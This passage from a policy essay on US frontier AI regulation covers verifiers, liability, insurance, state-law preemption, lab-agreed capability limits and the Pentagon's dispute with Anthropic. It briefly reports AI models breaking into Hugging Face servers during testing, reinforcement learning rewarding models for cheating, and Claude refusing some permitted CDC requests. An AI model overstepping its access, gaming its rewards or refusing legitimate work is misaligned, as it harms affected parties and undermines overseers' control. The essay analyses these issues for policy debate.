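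But the smaller office would often find mistakes only after a release. It would also need staff at least as good as the verifiers' to tell a careless test from a reasonable disagreement.

Verifiers would have few possible customers. If there were five labs, a verifier that offended one would lose a fifth of its market. Anthropic therefore suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

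Khan questions whether the United States needs private verifiers. Governments usually outsource assessments because there are too many for them to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government evaluators could start sooner, wouldn't depend on the labs for income, and could work closely with people who hold classified information. If new versions and internal models added much more work, a mix of government and private verifiers might make sense. Under ARI's proposal, the government would do the checking until a healthy private market developed, and would keep the power to step in after that.

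### Liability and compulsory insurance

Governments can also influence labs by making them pay for the harm they cause. Winter and Bullock doubt that existing American law gives labs enough reason to be careful, and want legislatures to reform it. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, but Khan notes that it doesn't settle who could sue, how careful a lab must be, or whether following the federal rules would protect it in court. Anthropic proposes that compliance should give a lab no immunity.

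The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A court hearing a case like the Hugging Face break-in would have to decide how securely a lab should isolate a model during testing, with few established practices to guide it. If the lab were liable for the break-in itself, the victim would only have to show that the lab's model did it.

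Courts could apply that rule without a large testing agency, but they would still need evidence. A victim might know only that an unknown program broke into a server, while the lab had the records linking that program to a model. Liability would therefore work better if labs also had to keep records of what their agents did and report serious incidents. Liability would still be a weak deterrent against a disaster that cost more than the lab was worth.

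Compulsory insurance would make labs pay for some of that risk in advance. Suppose the law required each lab to carry $100 billion of cover against a catastrophe. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a lab with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year would pay $100 million a year. If its safety work cut that chance to one in ten thousand, it would pay $10 million, saving $90 million a year.

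The insurer would have to tell those two labs apart without a claims record for either, so it would need much the same tests and access as a regulator. If no insurer offered cover, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier development unless the government provided the insurance itself.

Legislators could instead require every lab to contribute when one causes a disaster, as in the nuclear industry. This shared fund would give each lab a financial stake in its rivals' safety and a reason to support outside inspections. But if five labs each owed up to $100 billion, the fund would cover at most 5% of a $10 trillion disaster.

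### Replacing state laws before the federal system works

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt, or override, state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covering the same risks is "in place". Supporters of preemption argue that labs should follow one set of national rules instead of different rules in each state. Winter and Bullock agree in principle, but say the burden of conflicting state rules on frontier developers is almost purely hypothetical so far.

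Congress can cancel a state law with one clause, but a regulator may need years to hire experts, write standards and approve evaluators. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws first, they will be gone before the federal system can replace them.

If a federal law overrode the state laws in July 2027 and its own rules took effect 18 months later, labs would have no legal duty in the United States to follow their safety frameworks until January 2029. Illinois would lose its first audits, which are due from January 2028. If the federal rules took as long as CISA's rule on reporting cyberattacks, which was still unfinished after four and a half years, the gap would last into 2032.

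A promise to wait until the federal framework is "in place" may not prevent this, because "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed a law or that the regulator is operating. A safer clause would keep state laws in force until the regulator published its standards, hired enough evaluators and completed its first reviews. Anthropic and ARI would both allow preemption only after Congress enacted a strong federal regime, and only for the functions that regime took over.

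Khan expects years of lawsuits over which state laws cover "the same frontier safety risks" and are therefore preempted. For example, a state law against AI tools that break into bank accounts could count as frontier safety or as ordinary consumer protection. Beier and MacCarthy would limit preemption to biological weapons and cybersecurity, which is narrower but wouldn't settle whether the bank account law is preempted.

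A broad preemption law would probably stay in force for years even if Congress never built the replacement, because so few bills pass. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 became law in 2023. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opinion in Congress seems to have moved further against preemption since then, because none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

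### Building capacity now and regulating later

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now but prepare thoroughly enough to regulate well if they had to. "Radical" refers to the budget. They think governments should spend almost without limit on useful preparation, because AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In their view, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost.

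The first proposed step is to require labs to report to the government. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send officials an email every few months. Other proposals include stronger protection for whistleblowers, more money for CAISI, and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Agencies should also be able to update the definitions in AI laws. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass another bill.

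A serious objection to this strategy is that a government might miss the moment to act. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being enough if AI that could transform society is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they give no test for when that has happened. Their own evidence suggests that officials would notice late, because institutions often underestimate exponential growth, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power for more than a decade. Officials might then need a new law, and Congress passes few.

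Their essay came out in April 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before GPT-6.2 Astra beat UK AISI's hardest cyber range. Some readers will think the moment has already arrived. Winter and Bullock also argued that their policies were more politically realistic than stricter ones. That argument is weaker now that three bills in Congress would let the government block a model, although none has passed.

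Rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs, which are on their own list of tools, may be part of the answer. Such rules would remove the need for an emergency vote, but the government would need to fund the testers straight away so that they could recognise the trigger.

### Limits agreed among the labs

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control of the future. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control.

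Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8, so a lower score is better. Labs might agree, for example, not to train a model with a score below 7 until they had all shown that they could control one.

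Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. Evaluators can calculate it in hours on text the model hasn't seen, without paying experts to attempt long tasks. It is also a single number that can keep improving after a model has solved every problem in an ordinary test.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab could raise a model's score by making the model slightly worse at predicting text, while leaving its useful skills almost intact.

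Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. More reinforcement learning might also make models harder to control, because it sometimes rewards them for cheating.

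Even with a better measure, each lab would still gain by breaking the agreement if the others kept it, as in the two-lab game. Somebody would have to test every lab's models, including the unreleased ones, on text that none of the labs had seen. The labs might not trust a rival to do this, and a private tester couldn't force a lab to reveal a hidden model. The labs might also need protection from antitrust law. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty when labs share safety information, but an agreement to hold back products goes much further.

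The SAFE AI Act would give similar limits the force of law by letting the federal testing centre limit how fast each lab's capabilities grew. The centre would need a measure of growth that could withstand Kaplan's objections, and staff who could tell whether a lab was hiding its best model.

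## Can the state be trusted with the power to stop a model?

The SAFE Act would let a single politician, the Commerce Secretary, halt a lab's work. People who oppose a strong backstop worry that officials could use such a power to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help one of its rivals. They also worry that officials could come to depend on the labs they supervise, or make mistakes on technical questions that the labs understand better. Even an honest, competent regulator, they fear, might slow American labs down while Chinese ones carried on.

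The fear of political punishment is the easiest to test, because in 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut one lab off from the whole federal government and every military contractor.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic allowed its military customers some uses that it denied to other customers, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon didn't treat those terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

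That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to justify both threats, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

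Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The timing doesn't prove that officials meant to help OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

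Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dated three days after the public announcements.

### Two courts, opposite answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
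| **The risk it covers** | That an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| **Ruling** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| **Did officials retaliate against Anthropic?** | Yes | No |
| **Effect** | Blocks that designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

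In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair process. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and by the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from the memo's claim. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had been hostile in the press. Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract.

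In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could do that without secret access, by training a later version of Claude to refuse certain tasks. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, so it would have a chance to notice.

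The majority also held that a company can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about deception by hostile actors, and that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk just for being willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon finds too restrictive. CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

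The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions about why officials acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

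### The government's side

Supporters of the Pentagon say the dispute was about who decides how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's Joel Thayer (2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government or refuse its business, but can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

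The government had some evidence for this worry. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation. In 2025 Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" that an over-restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

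These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But these reasons don't explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts, so the order to contractors looks much more like punishment than caution.

The case is awkward for supporters of a backstop. They want the state to make labs keep their safety promises, but here the state penalised a lab for refusing to drop two of its safety restrictions.

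### What a licence would change

An official who controlled licences could pressure a lab much more quietly, by asking for another round of tests. If a month's delay cost Anthropic 5% of that month's sales, it would lose about $280 million at its recent rate. Some labs would give up a restriction the government disliked rather than lose that much, and the public might never find out.

But having no licensing system did not protect Anthropic. Officials used procurement law against it in March and export-control law in June, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, though that doesn't show that Commerce shared his motives. Still, refusing to create a regulator would leave officials with both existing powers and few rules about when they may use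 them.

### Who controls the testing centre?

Officials could also protect a favoured company by keeping quiet about its faults. CAISSI used to publish reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, but these suddenly stopped. In August members of Congress began asking why. By November the centre still wasn't publishing, according to ABC News, and the White House had not responded to specific questions about it.

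There may be an innocent explanation. The centre had lost staff and two directors, and some of its work may have become classified. But outsiders can't tell whether it was short of staff or had been ordered to keep quiet.

The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has become steadily more involved in running it. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, citing *The Information*, adds that a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. The informal reporting that two former officials described in November is part of the same shift.

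The coordination problem is believable. Commerce sent its June letter to Anthropic without consulting other departments, and a testing centre that the president's advisers listen to might have prevented that. The move could also bring the prominence and money its supporters hope for.

Those benefits come with a loss of credibility for the centre. The White House negotiated the September accord and wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so a finding that a signatory's model was dangerous would embarrass it. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but such evidence would be hard to obtain while the centre publishes nothing.

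A testing body can be independent even if it is part of the government. UK AISI is part of the British government, yet it published an account of its own failed test in August. Congress could give CAISI more money without giving the president more control over it.

### Can the labs capture their regulator?

Companies can influence a regulator even if it isn't corrupt. An evaluator who wants early access to a lab's next model, or hopes to work there later for several times the salary, has a reason to soften a report on the current model. If the lab supplied the data behind the test, the evaluator may not notice what the test leaves out.

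OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The centre needs both, and OpenAI may sincerely want a competent tester. But a small agency is in a weak position if its main supporters include a company whose models it tests.

Keeping lab staff out of the agency can deprive it of expertise and increase political control over it. When officials reportedly pushed out Collin Burns over his time at Anthropic, the centre removed a possible conflict of interest but lost his expertise. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so his removal may have increased political control more than it reduced the industry's influence.

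Labs can also shape the laws they will have to follow. The plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in June each limit the regulator. OpenAI's, for example, leaves the final decision on a release to the lab. Labs are entitled to make proposals, and some of theirs are demanding. But a legislature without technical staff may be unable to tell which details matter.

Critics sometimes add that large companies welcome regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. Suppose compliance cost $20 million a year. That is less than three hours of Anthropic's recent revenue, but 40% of a year's revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The three state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from their main duties. The criticism would apply more strongly to a licence that frontier developers of every size needed.

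Without a regulator, the labs write and interpret the rules themselves, so the public is still subject to their influence. But a regulator captured by the labs can be worse than none in one respect, because people may trust a model more once the government has approved it.

### Mistakes about technical facts

Even honest, independent officials will make mistakes. If dangerous models are rare, even a good test may stop more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose labs release 30 models a year and one is dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag an average of 2.9 safe models and 0.9 dangerous ones a year, so about three-quarters of the models it stopped would be safe.

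Requiring a second, independent test to agree would cut the share of safe models among those stopped to about a quarter. But the chance of missing a dangerous model would rise from 10% to 19%. The second test would also add little if both teams used the same methods and made the same mistakes.

A vague standard makes mistakes harder to correct. When the Washington court heard the Pentagon case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability alone makes a model a security risk, every frontier model qualifies, and officials can choose which company to act against.

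### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Koonin argues that no country can safely hold back its AI development, because it can't check whether its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors can monitor nuclear programmes because reactors and enrichment plants are large and leave physical traces. A data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone with a model's weights can copy them in seconds. Democracies would have to comply openly with a treaty, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret. Koonin adds that voters would not give up better medicine and higher productivity for long.

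His comparison fits a modest model trained on rented computers better than a frontier model, which needs an enormous data centre. But he is right that an inspector couldn't tell what was running inside just by seeing the building.

American and Chinese leaders began to discuss the problem in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that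 humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

These talks weaken the claim that China will never discuss limits, but they don't refute Koonin's argument, because neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's labs.

The strength of the China argument depends on what the backstop does. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If officials take a month to review each model before release while the lab's research continues, the lab keeps its full lead and its customers are still five months ahead. If officials make the lab work at half speed and Chinese labs don't slow down, the lead disappears in a year. The argument is therefore much stronger against the SAFE Act's limits on the growth of capabilities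 than against testing before release. It is weaker still against security rules that stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights.

Badly designed controls could also help China without making anyone safer. Rozenshtein warns that banning foreign employees from working with model weights, which may be the easiest kind of export control to defend in court, would make it hard for American labs to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

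### Legal limits on the power

Congress could guard against some of these dangers in the law that created the power. It could start by defining what officials must find before they stop a model and requiring them to apply the same test to comparable models from other labs. An official with a grudge would then need evidence about the model rather than complaints about its maker. The Pentagon case shows how much the wording matters. Anthropic won its challenge to the designation under the law that refers to an "adversary", but lost under the one with the looser phrase "otherwise manipulate". Even a clear standard can be technically wrong, though, and labs will lobby over its wording.

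A duty to publish findings would help expose both mistakes and favouritism. Other scientists could repeat the tests, and a missing report would be obvious. The duty has to be in the statute, because CAISSI was able to stop publishing. Officials would still need to withhold details that could help an attacker, so an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance should see the full reports.

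In principle, courts can stop an official who acts for an improper reason. Just Security cites a census case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation because it "seems to have been contrived". But judges defer more readily to the government when it cites national security, as the Washington court did. Courts can also be slow. The two rulings on the Pentagon's designation came nearly six and nearly seven months after Hegseth signed it, and the Washington court had refused in April to suspend it in the meantime. A lab whose model was offline that long might lose its customers even if it won its case. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that the September decision leaves companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

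Judicial review is also less useful against capture, because a lab will sue if a regulator wrongly blocks its model, but there may be nobody who can sue if it wrongly approves one.

A fixed term would make it harder for a president to replace a director who reported bad news, but only if the president needed a good reason to dismiss them. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement for the single director of a powerful agency. A fixed term would protect junior staff less, and it would not prevent a secure director from becoming too friendly with the labs.

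Congress could also have one body set the standard and another test models against it. Anyone who wanted to block a model for political reasons would then need the cooperation of two organisations, and each could catch the other's mistakes. The director of the NSA currently does both jobs for models' cyber abilities. Separating them would achieve little if both bodies answered to the same White House adviser or hired from the same few labs.

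None of these limits addresses the China argument, and some would add delay. They would also protect labs only from misuse of the new power. Unless Congress put similar limits on procurement and export-control law, an administration that couldn't justify stopping a model under the new rules could go back to using those laws.
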